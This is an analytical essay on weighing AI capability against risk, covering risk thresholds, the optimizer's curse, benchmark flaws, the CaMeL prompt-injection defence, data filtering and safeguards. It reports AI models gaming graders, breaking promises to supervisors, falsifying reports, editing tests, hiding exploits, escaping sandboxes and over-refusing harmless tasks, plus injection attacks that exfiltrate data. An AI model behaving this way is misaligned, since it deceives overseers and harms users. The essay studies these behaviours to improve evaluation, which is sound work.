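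To define "catastrophe", Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the value of acting without any knowledge, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the value of having a superintelligent agent pursue a random objective, which is much worse, because the agent competently rearranges the world in a way that nobody wants. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the objective must contain to stay above the threshold:

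bits of information ≥ D / attainability

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the threshold and the random-objective baseline, and it grows as that baseline gets closer to zero. Attainability is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. When attainability is low, describing one good outcome isn't enough, because that outcome will probably turn out to be impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs to describe about a million of them.

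The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must find the best possible way to pursue its objective. The true values of different outcomes must be independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. The outcomes the agent can achieve must also be unrelated to how good they are. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The formula keeps the same form.

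How worrying the result is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the random-objective baseline, with an allowance for its variability, is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. Supplying that minimum wouldn't guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues, however, think that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, which would be impossible in practice.

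They also prove that limited capability can be both safe and valuable, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent pursues its imperfect objective but is penalised for moving away from uninformed behaviour. If some of the best uninformed policies would turn out better than others, some combination of objective and penalty strength beats the starting point on average, however little information the objective contains. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. But the theorem shows only that a good level of capability exists, not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

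It isn't clear how much of this applies to current systems. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so it may not be optimising any objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with objectives that the designer keeps updating. If the result applies, a designer could see the ratio improve with every version until one of them went past the safe level, with no sign of danger in the earlier versions. That possibility is a good reason to limit capability directly.

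### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and tiers

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider it more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but they also consider it harder to check. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

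For example, a regulator might allow AI to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a major epidemic. In the biology forecasts, the median expert expected AI to add 1.2 points if it could match top virologists at troubleshooting experiments. That ability would then be a capability threshold, and a model that reached it would need safeguards that removed at least 0.7 points, or about 58% of the added risk.

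Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform these decisions without determining them, because the estimates are still unreliable. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it.

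Many industries use two risk limits instead of one. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the limits, operators in these industries typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This rule is stricter than maximising net value. A safeguard that costs $1 million and prevents $600,000 of expected harm has a negative net value, but an operator between the limits would probably still have to install it.

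Caputo and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose several tiers of expected harm, each with protections chosen in advance. A developer would classify a system before training, at later stages, and again after release, because a new jailbreak can make an old model more dangerous. Each boundary would have a safety buffer for measurement error, with larger buffers in higher tiers. If the top tier started at a 1% risk and had a buffer of half a percentage point, a system with an estimated risk of 0.7% would go in the top tier.

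If protections can't bring the risk down to an acceptable level, the developer shouldn't deploy the system. This could rule out some extremely capable systems, because attackers can currently remove or get around the protections.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity would be the shared measure.

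The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI wants all the leading laboratories to follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped a closed training environment.

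Because the limit is measured relative to people, it could rise if human abilities improved, perhaps with help from AI, even if nobody had become better at monitoring AI. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards would have to prevent this, so the proposal depends on how demanding that requirement is.

*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" the same day. Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A speed limit gives people more time at each level of capability but doesn't cap the level AI eventually reaches. OpenAI's limits would cap it, but only until a developer could justify the next step.

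### The cost of a limit

The main objection to fixed limits is that they leave out the benefits people give up. Suppose a medical AI would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so a yearly limit of 0.05% would block a system that saves a net 9,000 lives a year on average. Delay can also create risks, for example if defenders have to wait for a tool that finds software flaws while attackers already have one.

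Koessler and colleagues reply that benefits should always count when a regulator defines a limit, even if they don't count when a company applies it. A regulator that knew about the 10,000 lives could have chosen a limit of 0.2%. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly weigh benefits against harm when they set acceptable levels of risk in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation.

Reconsidering the limit for each system would mean relying on an estimate of a very rare disaster, often from the company that wants to sell the system. If the medical AI's true chance of causing a disaster were 1% instead of 0.1%, it would be expected to kill as many people as it saved. That is a tenfold error, and the biology forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of 200. Caution also does less harm if limits can rise, because the system could go ahead once better safeguards brought the risk below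 0.05%. The loss would be the lives it could have saved in the meantime.

Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count but think they are even harder to measure than risks, so they would focus on harm for now. This reply is weaker, because leaving benefits out has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

Shipping regulators have used a ratio to set the limit itself. They chose aviation for its good data and excellent safety record, calculated its ratio of societal risk to benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. For example, a system that proved a famous conjecture might earn its developer almost nothing.

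## How selection and incentives distort the ratio

A limit on risk offers little protection if the risk estimate for the chosen design is too low. The estimate for the design that wins a comparison usually is too low, even when competent and honest people made all the estimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company compares twenty designs that are equally capable and, unknown to it, equally risky. Its risk estimates have log-normal errors, which multiply the true risk, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The design with the highest ratio will be the one whose risk the company underestimated most.

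On a logarithmic scale, these errors follow a bell curve. If one standard deviation is a factor of e, roughly two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of about 2.7 of the truth. The lowest of twenty draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning design's risk is typically understated by a factor of e^1.87, or about 6.5.

| Designs compared | Understatement if the typical error is a factor of 2.7 | If it is a factor of ten |
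|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 times | 7 times |
| 10 | 4.7 times | 35 times |
| 20 | 6.5 times | 74 times |
| 100 | 12 times | 320 times |

Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a factor of ten is not extreme. Comparing more designs also makes the winning design's ratio less reliable, even though a longer shortlist looks more thorough.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. The best option's estimate is correct on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

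The curse weakens when designs differ in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three designs whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2006 paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations for the winner. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to a simulation error and raised it to 0.54. With the corrected figure, if three designs' risks differ by successive factors of 2.7, the winner's risk is typically underestimated by a factor of 1.7, although the company picks the right design 73% of the time.

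Errors that all the designs share, such as a wrong count of criminal groups, don't produce the curse, because no design gains an advantage from them.

Uneven errors distort the choice more, because they favour the designs the company knows least about. Suppose one of the twenty has a well-documented risk of $500 a month, and the other nineteen are new designs that each have a true risk of $1,000 a month and estimates that are typically off by a factor of 2.7. The documented design would rank first in only about one comparison in 200, because the lowest estimate among the new designs would typically be about $160.

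Dividing by an estimated risk adds another bias, even when only one design is being considered. If a true risk of $1,000 is equally likely to be estimated at $500 or $2,000, a design with 100 points of capability gets a ratio of 0.2 or 0.05. The average is 0.125, but the correct ratio is 0.1.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the company would have expected before the analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that the blogger's own paper, published a year after theirs, used the same kind of method. In its simplest form, the company moves every estimate towards the average for similar designs:

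adjusted log risk = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true risks / (variance of true risks + variance of errors)

The estimate, the average and both variances are on a logarithmic scale. If the true risks vary as much as the errors do, w is 1/2, and the corrected estimate for a design that appears 6.5 times safer than average is about 2.5 times safer. If the typical error is a factor of ten and the true risks vary by a factor of only 2.7, w is about 0.16, and the corrected estimate for a design that appears 74 times safer than average is about twice as safe.

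In the original example, all twenty designs have the same true risk, so w is zero and every design is assigned the average. The company learns that risk gives it no reason to prefer one design over another.

Shrinking the estimates changes how good the winner looks, which matters for a risk budget or net value. It doesn't change which design comes first when all the errors are the same size and the designs are equally capable, but it can when the errors differ in size. The company would see that its estimates for the nineteen new designs vary about as much as they would from errors alone, so it would move them all close to $1,000, and the documented design would win.

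The two variances are hard to know. Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get these probability distributions, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog, raise the same objection. A company can get part of the answer by having several teams estimate the same design independently and comparing their estimates, but this won't reveal a mistake that all the teams make. The designs also have to be similar enough for their average to mean something, which wouldn't be true of a calculator and an autonomous agent.

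Shrinking pulls high risk estimates toward the average as well as low ones. With w at 1/2, a design that appears 20 times riskier than average is treated as only about 4.5 times riskier. That may be right for ordinary errors, but if a few designs really are far more dangerous than the rest, the formula will understate their risk. It would be wiser to investigate a very high estimate than to shrink it.

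### Ways to improve the ratio without reducing harm

A developer whose product is judged by a ratio has reasons to prefer some errors to others. The easiest way to raise the ratio is to leave out ways the product could cause harm, which can happen without any dishonesty. If one team finds five ways an agent could cause damage and estimates the total at $600 a month, while a more careful team finds twelve and estimates $900, the careful team's ratio for the same agent is a third lower.

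A developer can also raise the ratio by attributing harm to someone else. Suppose the general invoice agent's $600 of monthly damage includes $400 of wrong payments. The developer adds a button that staff must press to approve each payment, and classifies wrong payments as human error. If staff press the button without checking, the damage stays the same but the agent's ratio triples from 0.15 to 0.45. The same thing can happen in a pipeline when each team reports only the harm that begins in its own component. To prevent this, an evaluator has to count harm from the whole process, including harm to customers and outsiders.

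The choice of test can also distort the ratio. In R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, and about 53% of the records are. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged 97% of the harmless records safe but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

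A developer who runs several tests and reports only the best result reintroduces the optimizer's curse. With five equally noisy tests of the same property, the best result is on average 1.16 standard deviations too good.

### Training against the measure

Developers can also train a model to do well on the risk measure. This is fine if the training removes the behaviour that the measure is meant to detect, but not if the model only learns to give answers that the automated grader scores well.

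These two outcomes look identical whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each style is more common in the copy that was taught the grader prefers it, the model is following the grader's supposed preference over the users'.

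The documents had to show the grader's preferences conflicting with somebody else's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style might reasonably infer that users like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model could then recognise the test and give the answer the evaluator seemed to want.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

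In the most worrying experiment, which concerned honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | When taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and the same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

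Suppose a similar model was tested for safety where it believed the grader rewarded honesty, then deployed where it believed only finished tasks counted. It might break promises in 9% of cases during the test and in 87% of cases with customers. The risk estimate in the ratio would then be nearly ten times too low.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. This kind of cheating can also inflate the capability score. The paper cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests.

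The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was inconsistent on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers checked whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents and concluded this didn't explain the trend. In a validation test, the method usually identified whom a model had learned to please, but it often failed for a model trained to please users.

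Even so, the results weaken the case for treating a good score as proof of low risk. Højmark and colleagues warn in the summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that training against bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. The measured risk would then fall and the ratio would rise, but the model would be as willing as before to misbehave when it thought the grader would reward it for doing so.

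### When safety scores track capability

A ratio can also mislead when its two terms partly measure the same thing. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 for capability, and the evaluator calculates risk as 100 minus a safety score. If the safety test actually measures capability, the safety scores might also be 40, 60 and 80. The risks are then 60, 40 and 20, and the ratios are 0.67, 1.5 and 4. The strongest model has twice the capability of the weakest but six times the ratio, even though neither test measured whether it is dangerous.

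About half of the safety benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study had this problem, including some that test alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, which grades conversations, had a 79% correlation with capability. Results also differed within BBQ, a test for social bias whose questions either contain enough information to answer or don't. Scores on the answerable questions had a 77% correlation with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones had a −37% correlation. BBQ included the answerable questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported scores on them as a safety result.

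Later work supports the warning about BBQ. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models quite differently. They point out that two tests might disagree because each uses a different, valid meaning of a word like "bias".

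The relationship also depends on the scoring method. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 between general knowledge and the share of harmless records correctly cleared. The second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, another misleading result from a small sample.

Tests of what models tend to do give different results from tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to use dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. Ren and colleagues had found a similar pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. So some safety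 scores don't mainly measure capability, and anyone using a ratio has to check how their particular safety measure correlates with capability in models like the ones they are comparing.

Some of the link between capability and lower estimated risk is real, because more capable systems tend to have fewer accidents. The evaluator shouldn't remove that benefit from the risk estimate.

### Checks for a reviewer

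The simplest remedy for the optimizer's curse is to test the winner again on new material and discard the estimate that made it win. In the example with twenty designs, the new estimate would be as likely to be too high as too low. It would typically be about 6.5 times the old one, but that increase wouldn't mean the design had become more dangerous. The new tests should include at least one measure that the developer has never used for training or for choosing between versions.

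A company can spoil this check by repeating it until a design passes. Suppose the risk budget is $500 and five designs each have a true risk of $1,000, which tests typically misestimate by a factor of 2.7. Each design has a 24% chance of passing one fresh test, but the chance that at least one of the five passes is 75%.

Outsiders can help find harms the developer missed, provided they write their list before they see the developer's. They also shouldn't know which design is winning or have their pay depend on the result. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many harms both missed. If the developer lists 12 harm modes, the outsiders list 10, and 6 appear on both, a method ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The two lists cover 16, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because obvious harms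 tend to appear on both lists.

A reviewer should then recalculate the ratio using the winning design's largest plausible risk. The narrow invoice agent's ratio is twice the general agent's, so its lead disappears if its true risk is $400 instead of $200 and the general agent's estimate is right. That could easily happen when estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.7. Multiplying both risks by the same factor would leave the order unchanged, so each design needs an upper risk estimate based on its own evidence.

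Ben-Haim suggests choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet a requirement. If errors in risk are measured on a logarithmic scale, this rule can reverse a ranking by ratio. Suppose the risk budget is $1,000 and two designs are equally capable. The first has an estimated risk of $100 with a typical error of a factor of ten, and the second $300 with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The first has three times the capability-to-risk ratio, but one typical error would raise its risk to $1,000. The second would reach $1,000 only with an error about three times its typical size on the logarithmic scale. The developer has a reason to understate these error sizes, so the reviewer should get them from somebody else.

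## Comparing real designs on capability and risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that safer designs are often slower, more expensive or less capable. For example, an agent that explains its reasoning in words people can follow may be slower than one that doesn't. Shah and colleagues advise developers to expand the Pareto frontier, usually by improving the performance of a safe design. For developers who then have to pick one design, they recommend testing both the safety gain and the performance loss on tasks as close to real deployment as possible.

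Some design changes increase capability and reduce risk. For example, models that write out their reasoning solve harder problems and are easier to oversee. Other changes probably give up too much capability for the safety they add. An agent that picked at random from its best few per cent of plans would be less likely to exploit a flaw in its instructions, but it would also plan worse on every task, and Shah and colleagues don't expect the tradeoff to be worthwhile.

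### Separating instructions from data

An invoice agent that reads emails and makes payments is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program that sets which tools the agent may use and when. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools, so instructions hidden in an email reach only a model that can't make payments. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check every action against a security policy before carrying it out.

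According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

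In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which an orchestrator hands out work to specialists. They found that a team can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In one test, the user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator never followed that instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

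Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for talking to each other, one for trusted instructions and one for data. They compared the designs on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks that included an attack. In the table, the first ratio divides the percentage of ordinary tasks completed by the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The second replaces the attack success rate with the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

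| Model and design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Ratio | Ratio with upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no CaMeL | 78.4% | 36.1% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1, CaMeL in each agent | 38.1% | 0.5% | 76 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL | 24.7% | 0.0% | Infinite | 62 |
| GPT-5.5, no CaMeL | 86.6% | 0.0% | Infinite | 217 |
| GPT-5.5, CaMeL in each agent | 73.2% | 0.0% | Infinite | 183 |
| GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL | 66.0% | 0.0% | Infinite | 165 |

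For GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL ranks first on both ratios, even though it fails three quarters of the ordinary tasks. For GPT-5.5, the first ratio doesn't distinguish between the designs, and on the second ratio, having no defence ranks first.

To apply the other rules, suppose a company gives the GPT-4.1 team 1,000 tasks a month. Each completed task is worth $5, one task in 100 contains an attack, and each successful attack costs $1,000.

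| Design | Value of completed tasks | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | $3,920 | $3,610 | $310 |
| CaMeL in each agent | $1,905 | $50 | $1,855 |
| Multi-CaMeL | $1,235 | $0 | $1,235 |

Putting CaMeL in each agent gives the highest net value, and is also the best choice under a risk budget of $500 a month. The undefended team would have the highest net value if a successful attack cost less than about $570, and multi-CaMeL would if it cost more than about $13,400. Multi-CaMeL has the highest capability-to-risk ratio at any of these costs.

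Replacing GPT-4.1 might be better. On this benchmark, undefended GPT-5.5 completes more tasks than any of the GPT-4.1 designs and resists attacks at least as well. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that its record of no successful attacks may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tried in large-scale tests. At the same prices, CaMeL would be worth adding to each GPT-5.5 agent if such attackers beat the undefended team more than 6.7% of the time, which seems achievable for a determined criminal, and if CaMeL still stopped them.

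Most of the lost tasks come from CaMeL's central idea, which is that the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. It can't add a step when an email turns out to mention a second invoice. Stronger models seem to lose fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL cut GPT-4.1's success from 81.2% to 48.2% but GPT-5.5's only from 87.5% to 79.5%. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9%, a larger drop than GPT-5.5's.

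Test conditions also matter. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in the prompt-injection benchmark, perhaps because it recognised the kind of test. Without defences, it completed 69.1% of all tasks but 91.1% of the 45 it never refused. A company that relied on the first figure might badly underestimate the model's capability. This illustrates why Shah and colleagues want tests that resemble deployment.

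The attack figures also leave out several kinds of harm. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so they tested whether an attacker could add actions to the plan, not whether one could corrupt the data in a legitimate action, for example by changing the account number on a payment. Policies can block some of these attacks, but they further reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, reports that with policy checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category got through on a model called MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Two attacks also got past the basic separation when the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The agent wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose among them. The same paper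 reports near-perfect security with no loss of tasks for another design, Randori, which would expand the frontier if the result holds up elsewhere.

CaMeL can cause accidents too. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator carried on because it had already fixed its plan. An undefended agent might have noticed the mismatch. The ratio also leaves out computing use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88 times an undefended agent's usage. Extra checks against fake buttons and banners raise the figure to 6.57 times, but an attack that alters a screenshot's pixels still gets past them.

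### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

A developer can also change what a model learns by filtering its pretraining data to remove text on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Training these models to refuse is a weaker safeguard, because a user can retrain them to stop refusing. A user who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to find the material and teach it to the model.

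The stage at which an evaluator measures risk can therefore determine which design wins. In this invented comparison, risk is the percentage of dangerous questions a model answers usefully.

| Design | General capability | Risk as released | Ratio | Risk after retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 70 | 5% | 14 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Filtered data | 69 | 30% | 2.3 | 40% | 1.7 |

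As released, the refusing model has about six times the filtered model's ratio, but after an attacker's retraining it has less than half. The first comparison is closer to deployment for a model that people can use only through the developer's website, and the second is closer for an open-weight model. Both models would fall within a 50% risk budget as released, but only the filtered model would after retraining. The developer could also combine filtering with refusal training, which would probably work better than either alone.

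Evaluators often test hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the ratio depends on whether they count the raw score or only the points above guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%. If filtering cut a model's score from 60% to 30%, the raw score would halve, but the score above guessing would fall sevenfold, from 35 points to 5. At equal general capability, the filtered model's ratio would be twice as high using raw scores and seven times as high using points above guessing. Neither figure measures how much harder it has become to cause an epidemic, since an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

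The benefits are just as easy to miscount. A general benchmark may contain hardly any virology, so a filter could remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need without changing the capability score. Shah and colleagues warn that suppressing a dangerous capability may damage too many beneficial uses to be practical. A net-value estimate would include that loss if the developer asked vaccine researchers what the knowledge was worth to them, though a designer serving only accountants could ignore it.

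The same trade-off applies to filtering training data to prevent misalignment. Text predicting that AI will turn against people may teach models to behave that way, so Shah and colleagues suggest filtering it out. But a model that has never read about misalignment may be less useful for research on preventing it. For that research, Shah and colleagues propose training a separate version with tighter safety measures. This makes more sense than looking for one training set with the best ratio, because the few people who need a model with this knowledge can use one while everyone else uses the filtered version.

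A model trained on filtered data may still be able to use the missing facts if it has a search engine or a user pastes in a scientific paper. Evaluators should therefore test the model with the tools its users will have. A test of hazardous biology doesn't measure other harms, such as hacking or deception.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells two versions of its most capable public model, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, block exploit writing and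 most biology research. An older model answers those requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

If capability refers to the underlying model, Fable and Mythos are equally capable, and Fable has the higher ratio as long as its safeguards prevent some harm. If it refers to the answers customers get, the safeguards lower Fable's capability. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that they took 5.1 points off the previous Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If Mythos scored at least 51 on the same test, a drop of that size is at most 10%, and Fable would still have the higher ratio if the safeguards removed more than a tenth of the risk.

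The safeguards probably block fewer harmless requests now. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic had acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the first safeguards were conservative and would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fewer blocks are an improvement if the blocked requests were harmless, but the number would also fall if the classifier missed more attacks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. To check this, a reviewer would need to know the share of harmful requests that get through, as well as the number of blocks.

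Who has access to a model can matter more than the model itself or its classifiers. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would use the model for an attack that does $1 million in damage, but only one vetted user in a million would try. Without classifiers, the expected damage is $100 per user if the model is public and $1 if only vetted users have access. Classifiers that stop 98% of attempts would reduce the public figure to $2, which is still twice the figure for vetted users without classifiers.

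| System | Expected harm per user |
|---|---|
| Mythos, open to everyone | $100 |
| Fable, open to everyone | $2 |
| Mythos, vetted users only | $1 |

Under these assumptions, vetted Mythos is more capable than Fable and less risky per user. But a per-user ranking leaves out the number of users, which a developer with a budget for total harm has to include. Ten million Fable users would account for $20 million of expected harm, and 1,000 Mythos users for $1,000.

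Choosing by net value would give different users different versions, because a company that looks for flaws in its own software may gain a great deal from looser cybersecurity safeguards, while an accountant gains almost nothing. In a test of 1,829 known vulnerabilities that Pogorelec describes, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, or about 150 more. Fable's fallback for such work is an older Opus model. Anthropic has divided its customers in roughly this way, which it couldn't have done by picking whichever version had the higher ratio.

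The fallback is also a source of risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 models' safeguards ran on the fallback model. An evaluator who tested only the main model would have missed all of them. The safeguards also don't address misalignment, so if the shared model tends to deceive people, both versions will.

### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

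A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If Mythos 5 and 5.2 were equally capable, dividing capability by this rate would give Mythos 5.2 a ratio about 12.6 times as high as Mythos 5's (39/3.1).

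This is a large improvement, and chance is unlikely to explain it. But it covers one behaviour. If that behaviour accounted for a share s of Mythos 5's total risk, and nothing else changed, then

new total risk / old total risk = 1 − s × (1 − 1/12.6)

If s, this behaviour's share of total risk, were 20%, total risk would fall by about 18%. If s were 50%, it would fall by about 46%, less than a twofold reduction. Total risk would fall 12.6-fold only if this behaviour were the whole of the risk.

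Even for this one behaviour, the risk may have fallen by less than the measured rate did. The test counts scenarios rather than damage, so reading a stray file may count the same as using a stolen password. The sandbox was also already weak, so the test mainly measures whether a model takes an opening. In an ordinary sandbox, the model would have to find one first. Suppose that Mythos 5 would find an opening in one task in 10,000 and that Mythos 5.2, being a better hacker, would find an opening in one task in 1,000. If each took its openings at the measured rate, they would escape in 3.9 and 3.1 tasks per 100,000 respectively, and nearly all of the improvement would be gone.

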